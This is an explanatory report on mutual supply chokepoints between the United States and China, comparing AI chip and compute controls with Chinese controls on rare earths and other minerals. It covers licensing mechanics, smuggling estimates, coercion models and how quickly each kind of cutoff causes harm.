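# Chips against critical minerals: how stable are mutual supply chokepoints between the United States and China?

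## The two dependencies and what stability means

The United States and China each rely on the other for goods that they cannot quickly get elsewhere. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the advanced chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and the machines that make those chips. China refines most of the world's rare earths (a group of 17 metals) and nearly all of its gallium, and it is a leading supplier of several other minerals used in cars, radar and missiles. Both governments have imposed export controls on these goods, which forbid sales abroad or require a licence for them. In a truce on 30 October 2025, they suspended the newest controls but did not repeal them.

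A state imposes a cutoff when it stops or sharply reduces a supply, whether through a ban, withheld licences or delay. The United States and China can now each do this to the other, and the outcome is far from clear. Fear of retaliation might hold both back. Alternatively, each cutoff might provoke a larger one, or lead buyers to find other suppliers until neither side has much left to threaten with. *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes China's strength as upstream, in raw and refined materials, and America's as downstream, in finished technology and the know-how behind it.

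### AI chips and compute

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's output fits its training data. Most of that work is multiplication that can run in parallel. Running the finished model for users takes the same kind of arithmetic. The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which the American firm Nvidia originally made for video games.

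Compute is the total processing power available for training and running AI models. A developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users, so a government that limits a rival's chips limits all of these at once. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, puts the world's AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the total at the end of 2025. Everyone else, including China, owned the remaining 29 percent.

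No firm makes an AI chip from start to finish. *Chips & tokens at the fault lines* (Natalucci and Rebucci, 2026) traces how rising costs split the industry into specialists, with very few firms at each step. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no factories. Designers need special software to lay out billions of transistors, and *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) names three companies whose programs are used to design every advanced chip: Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. The design then goes to a fabrication plant, where lithography machines use light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells machines that print with it. ASML buys its optics from Zeiss and its lasers from Trumpf, both German. Taiwan's TSMC makes most leading-edge logic chips, which do the calculating. Samsung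 and SK Hynix, both South Korean, dominate memory chips, including the high-bandwidth memory that supplies data to AI processors fast enough to keep them working. MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* puts five countries on the critical path.

Nvidia's lead rests partly on software. Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025), in *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, point to CUDA, the programming platform that Nvidia bundles with its GPUs. CUDA has become the industry standard, so customers who switch to another chip also have to rework their code. The size of Nvidia's lead depends on which chips are counted. *Taiwan at the Core*, a June 2026 report from Taiwan's government, puts GPUs at 82 percent of the market for AI server chips in 2025 and Nvidia at 93 percent of the market for discrete GPUs in 2024. Multiplying the two gives Nvidia about three-quarters of AI server chips, which is below the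 usual estimates, though the calculation is rough because the years and categories do not quite match. Most of the rest are custom chips that cloud companies design for themselves. This matters little for American leverage, since the two largest designers of custom chips, Google and Amazon, are also American. The third largest is China's Huawei, with about 18 percent of the custom segment.

The weakness in the American position is that allies control much of the chip supply chain. According to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated, exposing bottlenecks* (2025), the United States has 51 percent of chip design, 68 percent of design software and intellectual property, and 47 percent of manufacturing equipment, but only 10 percent of wafer fabrication. Washington compensates with an extraterritorial rule, an export control that also covers goods made abroad with American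 inputs or technology. The rule applies widely because, as Natalucci and Rebucci note, every modern chip depends at some stage on American software or tools.

### Rare earths, gallium, germanium and antimony

Rare earths are not especially rare in the Earth's crust. Their most important strategic use is in permanent magnets, which turn electric current into motion in car motors, drones and missile guidance systems. Neodymium and praseodymium make the magnets strong, and small amounts of the scarcer "heavy" rare earths, dysprosium and terbium, let them work when hot. Matthews (2025), in *China's rare earth export restrictions threaten Washington's military primacy*, cites dysprosium in the electric motors of the F-35 fighter and yttrium in jet engines and high-frequency radar.

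Gallium is used in compound semiconductors for radar, lasers and high-performance computers, and these chips have no effective substitute in many defence uses, according to the US Geological Survey summary *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026). Germanium is used mainly in fibre-optic glass and infrared lenses, and also in satellite solar cells (Tolcin, *Germanium*, 2026). The leading uses of antimony are flame retardants, ammunition and lead alloys (Klochko, *Antimony*, 2026).

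The United States has less trouble mining rare earths than processing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Rare Earth Elements and U.S. Supply Chains* (2026) lists American mines as the second-largest source of rare earths in 2025, with 51,000 tonnes against China's 270,000, but the United States relied on imports for 67 percent of its supply of most of them. Even a high-grade deposit usually contains less than 10 percent rare earths by weight, several of the elements are tightly bound in the same crystal, and thorium or uranium often comes with them. A refinery has to separate the nearly identical elements, dispose of the radioactive material and produce pure oxides. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, the metals into alloys, and the alloys into magnets. The gap between mining and refining is wider for heavy rare earths. American mines produced minerals containing them in 2025,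 but Johnston (2026), in *Rare Earths (Heavy)*, found no American company refining them at a sustained commercial scale, and US imports of terbium in 2021–24 came entirely from China.

Gallium is a similar case. It is a by-product of bauxite, the ore of aluminium, which contains about 50 parts per million of it. A refinery recovers the gallium only if its owner has added the equipment. The world's bauxite holds over a million tonnes of gallium, but annual production is about 900 tonnes, and the United States has recovered none from ore since 1987. The International Energy Agency (IEA) warns that because gallium and germanium are by-products, higher prices do little to increase their supply.

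Refining stays concentrated because it costs more elsewhere. The IEA estimated in July 2026 that a refinery outside the dominant supplier country costs 20 to more than 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Much of the equipment is also hard to buy outside China, where only one company supplies the machines for one technique that improves magnet performance. Its machines reportedly cost over ten times as much as Chinese ones.

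The table compares the two positions. Its rare earth figures come from the IEA's *New projects, partnerships and policies are needed to address supply chain risks* (2026) and cover the four elements that matter most for magnets.

| Step | Leading supplier | Share of world market or output | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia (United States) | over 90% | Gambacorta and Shreeti |
| Chip design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | over 85% together | Kundojjala and colleagues |
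| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | sole supplier | MacroPolo |
| Advanced chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% | MacroPolo |
| Magnet rare earths, mining | China | about 60% | IEA |
| Magnet rare earths, refining | China | over 90% | IEA |
| Permanent magnets | China | almost 95% | IEA |
| Primary gallium | China | 99% | Schnebele |
| Germanium | China | largest producer, no reliable share | Tolcin |
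| Antimony, mining | China | about 36% | Klochko |

China has much less control over antimony than over gallium, although commentary on the "mineral weapon" tends to list them together. China mined 40,000 tonnes of antimony in 2025, but Russia mined 32,000 and Tajikistan 22,000, and there are workable substitutes for antimony in flame retardants.

### What makes a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that one country controls so fully that buyers have no adequate substitute in the short run. Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, sets three tests for a chokepoint in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026): a single country or a coalition of close allies must hold a near-monopoly, buyers must have no quick substitute, and the controlling country must be able to hurt the target badly while hurting itself little. The third test is about leverage,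 which is the harm a supplier can do with a cutoff minus the harm it does to itself. That self-harm consists of the sales, customers and future market share that its own firms lose.

Rare earths pass all three tests. China's refining share meets the monopoly test. On substitutes, Fishman notes that a typical mining project takes nine years to reach production, and that even the US Treasury Secretary's optimistic forecast for breaking China's hold was two years. On relative pain, he compares the roughly $3.4 billion China earned from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024 with an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that a 30 percent disruption in American supplies of neodymium alone would cut US output by 2.2 percent, or more than $600 billion.

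That comparison is uneven because it sets China's lost revenue in a year against a modelled loss to the whole American economy, and it leaves out the customers China would permanently lose. When China restricted exports in 2025, some manufacturers cut production and flows later recovered, so the $600 billion describes a lasting disruption. Still, even if the American loss were one-twentieth as large, it would exceed China's. The IEA's figures on cars show why. Tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, so carmakers would willingly pay the higher price and would be in trouble only if they could not buy rare earths at all.

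Medical masks fail. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its masks from China, and when Beijing kept supplies at home, American shelves emptied. It looked like a chokepoint. But masks are simple to make, they were plentiful again by summer, and within a year American factories had quadrupled their output of N95s. The dominant share was real and the substitute was a few months away. (A market can also fail on relative pain. Canada sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States, but American refineries and power grids need Canadian energy, so a tariff hurts both.)

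AI chips fit the idea of a chokepoint less neatly than rare earths do. Fishman counts them as a true chokepoint, and their market share plainly qualifies. But Natalucci and Rebucci put China at a third to a half of world demand for semiconductors of all kinds, so American chip firms lose a major market when Washington stops sales. The harm to China also takes a different form. A carmaker without magnets stops its production line within weeks, whereas an AI developer without the newest chips can continue, but more slowly and at greater expense.

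### Dependence as power

The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) that trade gives a state power over its partner because the state can interrupt it. How much power depends on what the partner gains from the trade and how hard the trade would be to replace. His main case was Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours to the south-east. By 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only a percent or two of Germany's trade, so a break would have hurt Bulgaria far more than Germany.

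The United States and China depend on each other for different goods, whereas the dependence Hirschman described ran mostly one way. Natalucci and Rebucci use this difference as a test. If only the United States could make a serious threat, we would expect China to give way or retaliate only for show. In 2025 China answered American measures with controls of comparable scope, which fits a two-sided standoff better.

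In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish sensitivity from vulnerability. Sensitivity is how much a country suffers before it changes any policy, and vulnerability is how much it still suffers after it has done what it can to adjust. In their example, two countries each import 35 percent of their oil. A price rise hurts both equally at first, but if one can switch to domestic wells at moderate cost, only the other is truly vulnerable. The United States was sensitive to China's hold on masks but hardly vulnerable to it. It is both sensitive and vulnerable to China's hold on heavy rare earths, at least for some years.

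### Deterrence, escalation, diversification

A standoff between two such suppliers can lead to deterrence, escalation or diversification. Deterrence means that a government wants to impose a cutoff but holds back because it fears retaliation. It is hard to observe because a government that never wanted a cutoff behaves the same way. Escalation means that each side responds to a cutoff with a wider one. Diversification means reducing dependence through other suppliers, domestic production, substitutes, recycling or stockpiles.

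Deterrence, escalation and diversification can all happen in the same year. A government may refrain from a total ban, tighten licences on a few products, and pay for new refineries at home, all out of the same fear. Escalation frightens buyers into diversifying, and diversification weakens the threat that deterrence depends on.

Whether deterrence holds during a confrontation depends on crisis stability, the condition in which neither side gains by striking first. The idea comes from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

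Let *S* be the harm a state suffers if the other side cuts it off first, *F* the harm it suffers if it goes first and the other side retaliates, and *p* the chance that the other side is about to act. If nobody acts, the harm is zero. The expected harm is *pS* from waiting and *F* from going first, so waiting is better as long as *p* < *F*/*S*. Suppose *S* is 100. If going first reduces the harm to 90, a government should wait unless it is more than 90 percent sure that a cutoff is coming. If going first reduces the harm to 30, the threshold falls to 30 percent.

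Supply cutoffs look safer than missiles on this measure. A nuclear first strike can destroy the weapons needed to retaliate, but an American chip ban doesn't damage China's refineries, so *F* stays close to *S*. Preparation widens the gap between them, because a state that chooses when to act can stockpile first. Carnegie reports that China stockpiled chips and equipment before American controls took effect.

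Long-run stability holds when neither side gains by building up against the other over the years. In a supply contest, building up means adding new controls, or new mines and chip plants that make the other's threats ineffective. A standoff can be stable in a crisis but not in the long run, and Natalucci and Rebucci think this is true of the present one. They expect several years of "unstable stability", with flare-ups that end in de-escalation. The United States is working toward independence in rare earths, and China is trying to make chips as good as the West's. Natalucci and Rebucci say the balance could break if either succeeded.

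## How a cutoff is imposed and how much harm it does

Either government can stop a supply without declaring an embargo, and most cutoffs in the present standoff have worked through licences. Officials make a sale illegal without a licence, then decide how many licences to grant, how quickly and on what terms. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the American system. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs the Chinese one and has borrowed several American techniques.

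### How Washington blocks a sale

Whether an export needs an American licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also tells exporters in advance how it will treat their applications. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and weaker chips. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* lists the conditions. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips in the United States, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of any users in China, Russia, Iran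 and several other countries who will access the chips remotely. Officials can hold up a shipment over any of these conditions.

The Entity List restricts particular buyers rather than particular goods. Once BIS adds a foreign company to it, suppliers need a licence to send it American goods, often including ordinary ones that would otherwise need no licence. In December 2024 BIS added 140 entities at once, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*.

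Listing a company achieves little if it can buy the same thing from a factory in Taiwan. The Foreign Direct Product Rule, the main American extraterritorial rule, closes that route. If a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and a Taiwanese foundry makes it with American machines, sending the chip to a listed firm without a licence breaks American law, even though the chip never enters the United States. BIS used the rule this way in October 2023, when it listed 13 Chinese entities that were developing advanced chips. As Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains, foundries then needed a BIS licence to supply them. Washington softens the rule for allies that cooperate. The December 2024 package exempted countries such as Japan and the Netherlands that adopted matching controls.

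Listed companies can also buy through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS responded with the Affiliates Rule, which applies the restrictions to any company that listed firms own by 50 percent or more, directly or indirectly. The rule adds their stakes together, so it covers a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another, although neither controls it. Exporters, rather than the government, have to trace the owners of every customer. Joseph Hoefer, who leads AI policy at a lobbying firm for technology companies, complained in Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) that firms would be "tied up chasing ownership records". Under the truce, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule until 9 November 2026, subject to extension.

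### Closing the gap for rented chips

All of these instruments control the movement of goods, so they don't cover a company that rents a chip over the internet. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the gap to a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not an export. Chinese companies could therefore legally rent chips in Malaysia or Japan that they could not legally buy. Tencent, for example, made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips at a Japanese cloud provider (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Other Chinese customers have reserved capacity in South-East Asia on contracts of five to seven years.

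The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on 16 November 2026 to end this. It took effect on 19 November, ahead of public comment. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The law still does not treat renting as an export, but the rule makes a data centre operator's supply of chips depend on who its customers are.

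Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to add up the computing power of different chips. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) equates 790 million units with about 50,000 H100s, so 12 million is roughly 760 of them. Tencent's 15,000 B200s would exceed the threshold about twenty times over even if a B200 were no faster than an H100. Morrison Foerster also explains that operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several sites, because it covers data centres that are networked into one system. A data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese firm. Manufacturers cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a foreign server. American controls often exempt foreign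 products with a small share of American content, but this one applies however small the share is.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or parent company in the United States. BIS chose these five countries because it considers them likely routes for diversion to China. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts recommendation systems for shops and social media, for which companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use many chips. Xinhua reported on 17 November 2026 that China's foreign ministry had called the rule "typical economic coercion".

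Another exception is that Chinese companies may still build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

### How Beijing blocks a sale

China's strongest controls on rare earths date from 4 April 2025, when MOFCOM and the customs administration began to require licences for samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement covers metals, oxides, alloys and certain finished magnets. It applies to every destination, so a shipment to a German carmaker needs a licence just as one to an American missile maker does. The exporter in China must apply and state who will use the goods and for what. MOFCOM may take up to 45 working days to decide. These controls stayed in force through the truce.

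China first required licences to export gallium, germanium and antimony, then in December 2024 banned their export to the United States in response to new American chip controls. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the part of that measure aimed at American military users. MOFCOM later suspended the ban on sales to the United States but kept the licence requirement and the bar on military users.

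The package of 9 October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths to the list and controlling the technology for mining, refining and magnet making. MOFCOM's Announcement No. 61 also gave China its own extraterritorial rule. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to export certain goods from one foreign country to another, such as magnets and the metal targets that chip plants use for coating, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The same requirement applied to rare earth products that foreign firms made with Chinese technology, following the logic of the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

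MOFCOM would in principle refuse licences to foreign military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries that those companies owned by 50 percent or more. It would review case by case any application involving logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips of 256 layers or more, the machines and materials for making either, or AI research with potential military uses. China could thus have used its control of minerals to counter American control of chips. TSMC, ASML and Samsung would have had to tell Beijing what they were making and for whom, and MOFCOM could have delayed their licences whenever Washington tightened its chip controls. It is unknown whether this would have worked, because MOFCOM suspended the package on 7 November 2025, before the provision on foreign-made goods took effect.

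### Changes that nobody announces

Officials in both countries can tighten or loosen a control without changing its text. The simplest way to tighten one is to process licence applications slowly. CLEPA, the association of European car-parts makers, said in June 2025 that Chinese authorities had granted only about a quarter of the several hundred applications its members had submitted for rare earths since April. MOFCOM had refused few of them outright. BIS can cause similar delays by returning an application "without action", which neither approves nor refuses it, so the exporter has to start again.

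Officials can also narrow or widen a licence, for example by limiting it to one customer, quantity or use. From December 2025, MOFCOM gave some Chinese magnet makers general licences that allowed a year of shipments to a named customer. The April 2025 rule had not changed, but it had become much less of an obstacle for those customers.

BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it now needs a licence for a given product. BIS does not have to publish these letters. Nvidia learned through one in April 2025 that it could no longer freely sell its H20 chip to China. In May 2025 BIS used letters to stop Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens from selling chip design software to Chinese customers, and in early July it lifted the restriction with further letters. Mayer Brown (2026) describes a much broader letter from June 2026, which imposed a licence requirement on the AI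 developer Anthropic for every foreign person in any country. The law firm calls the letter's reach unprecedented, and a customer has sued to overturn it.

The US government sometimes delays imposing a cutoff. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department began investigating it in 2024 but had put no export restrictions on it by early November 2026, when the Treasury Secretary complained of the delay. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Donald Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list in June 2025, a month after Commerce requested records of its sales.

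Companies often go further than the law requires. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a reported demand, made before the November rule, that Nvidia's cloud customers earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* that after the rule came out, some sellers refused to supply cloud firms that rented any capacity to Chinese customers, so a firm that would be legal at 700 H100s may get no chips.

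A suspended control can come back by default. China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony sales to the United States would have resumed on 27 November 2026 if MOFCOM had not extended the suspension. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that Beijing could have retaliated for the new chip rule in this way without announcing any new restriction. Beijing instead extended the suspension three days early.

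This flexibility makes it easier to calm a dispute, because officials can release licences without a public retreat. But the other side often cannot tell an order to restrict supplies from delays at an understaffed licensing office, and it may retaliate for a cutoff that nobody ordered.

### How much gets through

Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented data centres overseas and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to the Straits Times. The combined share, close to 40 percent, is an upper limit on what the rule can remove, since some rentals fall below the threshold, some serve exempt uses and some will get licences.

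Estimates of past chip smuggling into China vary widely. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 chips by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's compute. At the upper end of its range, most of China's AI compute would have been smuggled. Nanos and colleagues, writing a year later, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China. That would be on the order of a million H100s, at around 1.4 kilowatts for each chip with its server and cooling.

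Much of the evidence comes from customs records that disagree. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compares the $3.8 billion of servers that China recorded as imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 with the $0.6 billion that Malaysia recorded as exports to China. Nanos and colleagues find a far larger mismatch for Taiwan, where China's figure is 75 times Taiwan's. Legitimate trade explains much of that gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in only one of the two accounts. Nanos and colleagues have better evidence in the prices, which average $350,000 to $450,000 per server, far too much for ordinary machines. Even so, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims confidence in its total only to within an order of magnitude, and attributes the lack of data to smuggling and remote access.

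Minerals also reach banned buyers through third countries. Reuters found that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico, which mine very little antimony, jumped after China's ban of December 2024. More arrived in five months than in almost all of the previous three years combined. A ban on exports to one country is easier to evade than a licence requirement for all destinations, because buyers in any third country can resell. This gave MOFCOM a reason to apply its April 2025 controls to every destination.

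### What a threat can extract

How much a supplier can demand by threatening a cutoff depends on what the buyer would lose. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, *Econometrica*, 2026) models this mathematically. A powerful state, called the hegemon, asks a foreign firm or government to do something costly, such as dropping a supplier or paying a higher price, and threatens to cut off access to its goods if the target refuses. The target complies as long as the cost of the demand is smaller than the loss of access. The hegemon's power over the target is therefore the largest private cost the target will bear to keep access.

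Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has a future worth 100 with continued access to Nvidia chips and 40 without it. Washington's power over the company is the difference, 60. The company will drop its Chinese tenants if they are worth 30 to it, but if they are worth 70, it will keep them and do without new chips. In the model, as in the November rule, the punishment for refusing is exclusion from future supplies, which works only on a company that expects to need them.

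Threats to cut off supply are stronger when combined. If a firm buys three inputs from the same country and each is worth 20 to it, three suppliers acting separately can each demand at most 20. A government that can order all three to stop supplying if the firm refuses any demand can make a single demand worth up to 60. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon gains most by combining threats across as many relationships as it can. The American and Chinese export-control systems both help a government do this, since private suppliers in a competitive market would rarely coordinate such a boycott.

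The model also explains why Washington puts pressure on cloud companies. The Malaysian firm considers only its own lost rent, while the United States considers the effect on Chinese AI, which it may value far more. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same economists, adds that firms are often easier to coerce than their governments, because a government also considers the damage to the rest of its economy. Coercing a government makes sense when it can control firms that the hegemon cannot reach directly. The November rule targets both firms and governments by putting conditions on the data centres and threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

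The framework only partly fits the present contest. It describes one hegemon and targets that know what refusal would cost, so in equilibrium they comply and the hegemon never has to carry out its threats. In 2025 both governments carried out their threats, each against a rival able to retaliate. Much of American chip policy also aims to deny China compute rather than to win a concession, so the harm is itself the goal. Finally, the model's measure of power does not subtract the supplier's own losses, as leverage does.

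### Why the last few percent matter most

In a companion paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2024), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger conclude that a hegemon's power "increases disproportionally" as it comes close to controlling the whole supply of an input. A standard formula from trade economics explains this.

Let *w* be the share of a buyer's spending on some input that goes to one supplier. Let *s* be the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. If *s* is 5, a 1 percent rise in one supplier's price relative to the others cuts its relative sales by about 5 percent. Economists commonly combine the suppliers' prices into one overall cost, *P*, so that *P* raised to the power (1 − *s*) is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's part of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Taking away a supplier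 with share *w* therefore leaves a fraction (1 − *w*) of the sum, and solving for the new cost gives:

new cost ÷ old cost = (1 − *w*)^(−1/(*s* − 1))

With *s* = 5, the exponent is −1/4. If the lost supplier received 90 percent of the buyer's spending, the input costs 0.1^(−1/4), or 1.78, times as much as before. If it received 70 percent, the input costs 1.35 times as much.

| Lost supplier's share | Cost multiple, *s* = 2 | Cost multiple, *s* = 5 | Cost multiple, *s* = 10 |
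|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.19 | 1.08 |
| 70% | 3.3 | 1.35 | 1.14 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.78 | 1.29 |
| 99% | 100 | 3.16 | 1.67 |

At *s* = 5, the extra cost rises from 35 to 78 percent as a buyer's dependence on one country for an input goes from 70 to 90 percent. At 99 percent, it is 216 percent. A buyer at that level can remove nearly two-thirds of the extra cost by finding other suppliers for a tenth of its needs. This is the basis for the 2024 paper's finding that countries could gain much of the security they want without splitting up the world economy.

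The formula covers only the cost of the one input, but the buyer's overall loss also depends on how much it spends on that input. Clayton and colleagues measure power from the input's share of spending, the supplier's share of that input and the elasticity. They estimate that American power comes mainly from financial services and Chinese power mainly from manufacturing, so an account limited to chips and minerals leaves out one of Washington's strongest means of pressure.

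### When the line stops

The formula badly understates the harm from losing rare earth magnets. The IEA estimates that tripling rare earth prices would add 0.1 percent to the cost of a car, which implies that rare earths make up about 0.05 percent of that cost. If a cutoff multiplied their cost by 1.78, a $50,000 car would cost about 0.04 percent more, or $20, which is too little to worry a carmaker. Yet Ford stopped production of its Explorer in Chicago for a week in May 2025 because it lacked magnets.

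The formula goes wrong because it assumes that a buyer can always get by with less of an input at some price. If a motor is designed around a dysprosium magnet of a certain shape, no amount of extra steel or labour will replace that magnet. In the formula, the cost multiple rises without limit as *s* falls towards 1, and has no finite value at 1 or below. The elasticity also depends on time. A carmaker has almost no alternative next week, but with two years to redesign the motor it may have several. The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices. If Chinese firms make 95 percent of magnets, the others would have to produce twenty times as much.

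When a part has no substitute, lost output is a better measure of the harm. Suppose a carmaker loses $10,000 in revenue, net of the costs it saves, for each car it cannot build. It would pay almost $10,000 for the missing $25 worth of rare earths. That sum is the supplier's power in the sense of the *Econometrica* model, and it is hundreds of times the value of the goods. The price of a mineral is therefore a very poor guide to the harm that losing it can do.

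### Chips last, minerals run out

An AI chip keeps working after a cutoff. The target loses the chips it would have bought, so the harm starts small and grows. Suppose China had planned to double its compute every year and a cutoff stopped all additions. It would have about 94 percent of the planned amount after one month, half after a year, and a quarter after two years. A real cutoff is less complete, since Huawei and others continue to produce chips, but Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, also describes a widening gap. He estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027.

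The evidence from 2025 shows that the chip cutoff delayed Chinese AI companies more than it stopped them. Tencent's capital spending fell 24 percent in the third quarter from a year earlier, and its managers said the supply of AI chips was limiting it. The Financial Times reported that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, postponed a new model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, and went back to Nvidia chips for the training. Both companies kept serving their users.

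Factories, by contrast, use up minerals and magnets every day. Suppose a plant has six weeks of magnets in stock when the controls begin, and its supplier applies for a Chinese licence that day. If MOFCOM takes its full 45 working days to grant the licence, the plant will wait nine weeks and stand idle for three of them, losing about 6 percent of a year's output. With nine weeks of stock it would lose nothing, so a modest stockpile can cover a delay but not a lasting ban.

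The events of 2025 followed this pattern closely. China's exports of rare earth magnets fell by about half between March and April, and in May they were 74 percent lower than a year before. Suzuki suspended production of its Swift in Japan from late May, Ford stopped production in Chicago, and CLEPA reported that several plants and production lines in Europe had shut. Exports recovered over the summer, and by August they were higher than a year earlier. Most factories kept running, partly because they had stocks and partly because the shortage lasted only a few months.

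A car or fighter jet that already has its magnets works as well after a cutoff as before, and so does an installed chip. A minerals cutoff therefore hurts manufacturers within weeks but takes years to weaken an army that already has its equipment. Chip-making machines fall in between, since they last for many years but need spare parts and regular service.

Rented compute, like a mineral supply, can be cut off quickly. A tenant loses its capacity when the data centre ends the contract, whereas a company that bought its chips keeps them. Earlier American controls pushed Chinese firms towards rented chips abroad, which made part of China's compute more vulnerable to a sudden cutoff, and the November rule makes use of that. If data centres drop their Chinese tenants before the February deadline, the loss will come in months instead of years. Nanos and colleagues report that some operators with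 Chinese tenants are already trying to sell their Nvidia chips. Chinese companies may respond by training models at home and using foreign data centres mainly to run them, according to AIAIAI.FYI (2026), a news digest that summarises SemiAnalysis's work.

### What a cutoff costs the country that imposes it

Nvidia's losses are the clearest record of the harm American export controls do to American companies. After the government required a licence for the H20 chip in April 2025, the company wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use. It was also unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. Nvidia could afford this, since its revenue for the first of those quarters was $44 billion. The lasting loss is its position in China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that its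 share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Beijing was partly responsible, because it had also discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips.

Toolmakers lose less in absolute terms. Applied Materials, the largest American maker of chip-making equipment, estimated that the Affiliates Rule would cost it $600 million of revenue in its 2026 financial year, about 2 percent of its annual sales. The November 2026 rule may cost more. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total is not a measure of American firms' losses, because much of the business belongs to foreign cloud companies, some of it is only delayed, and Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers as long as demand exceeds supply.

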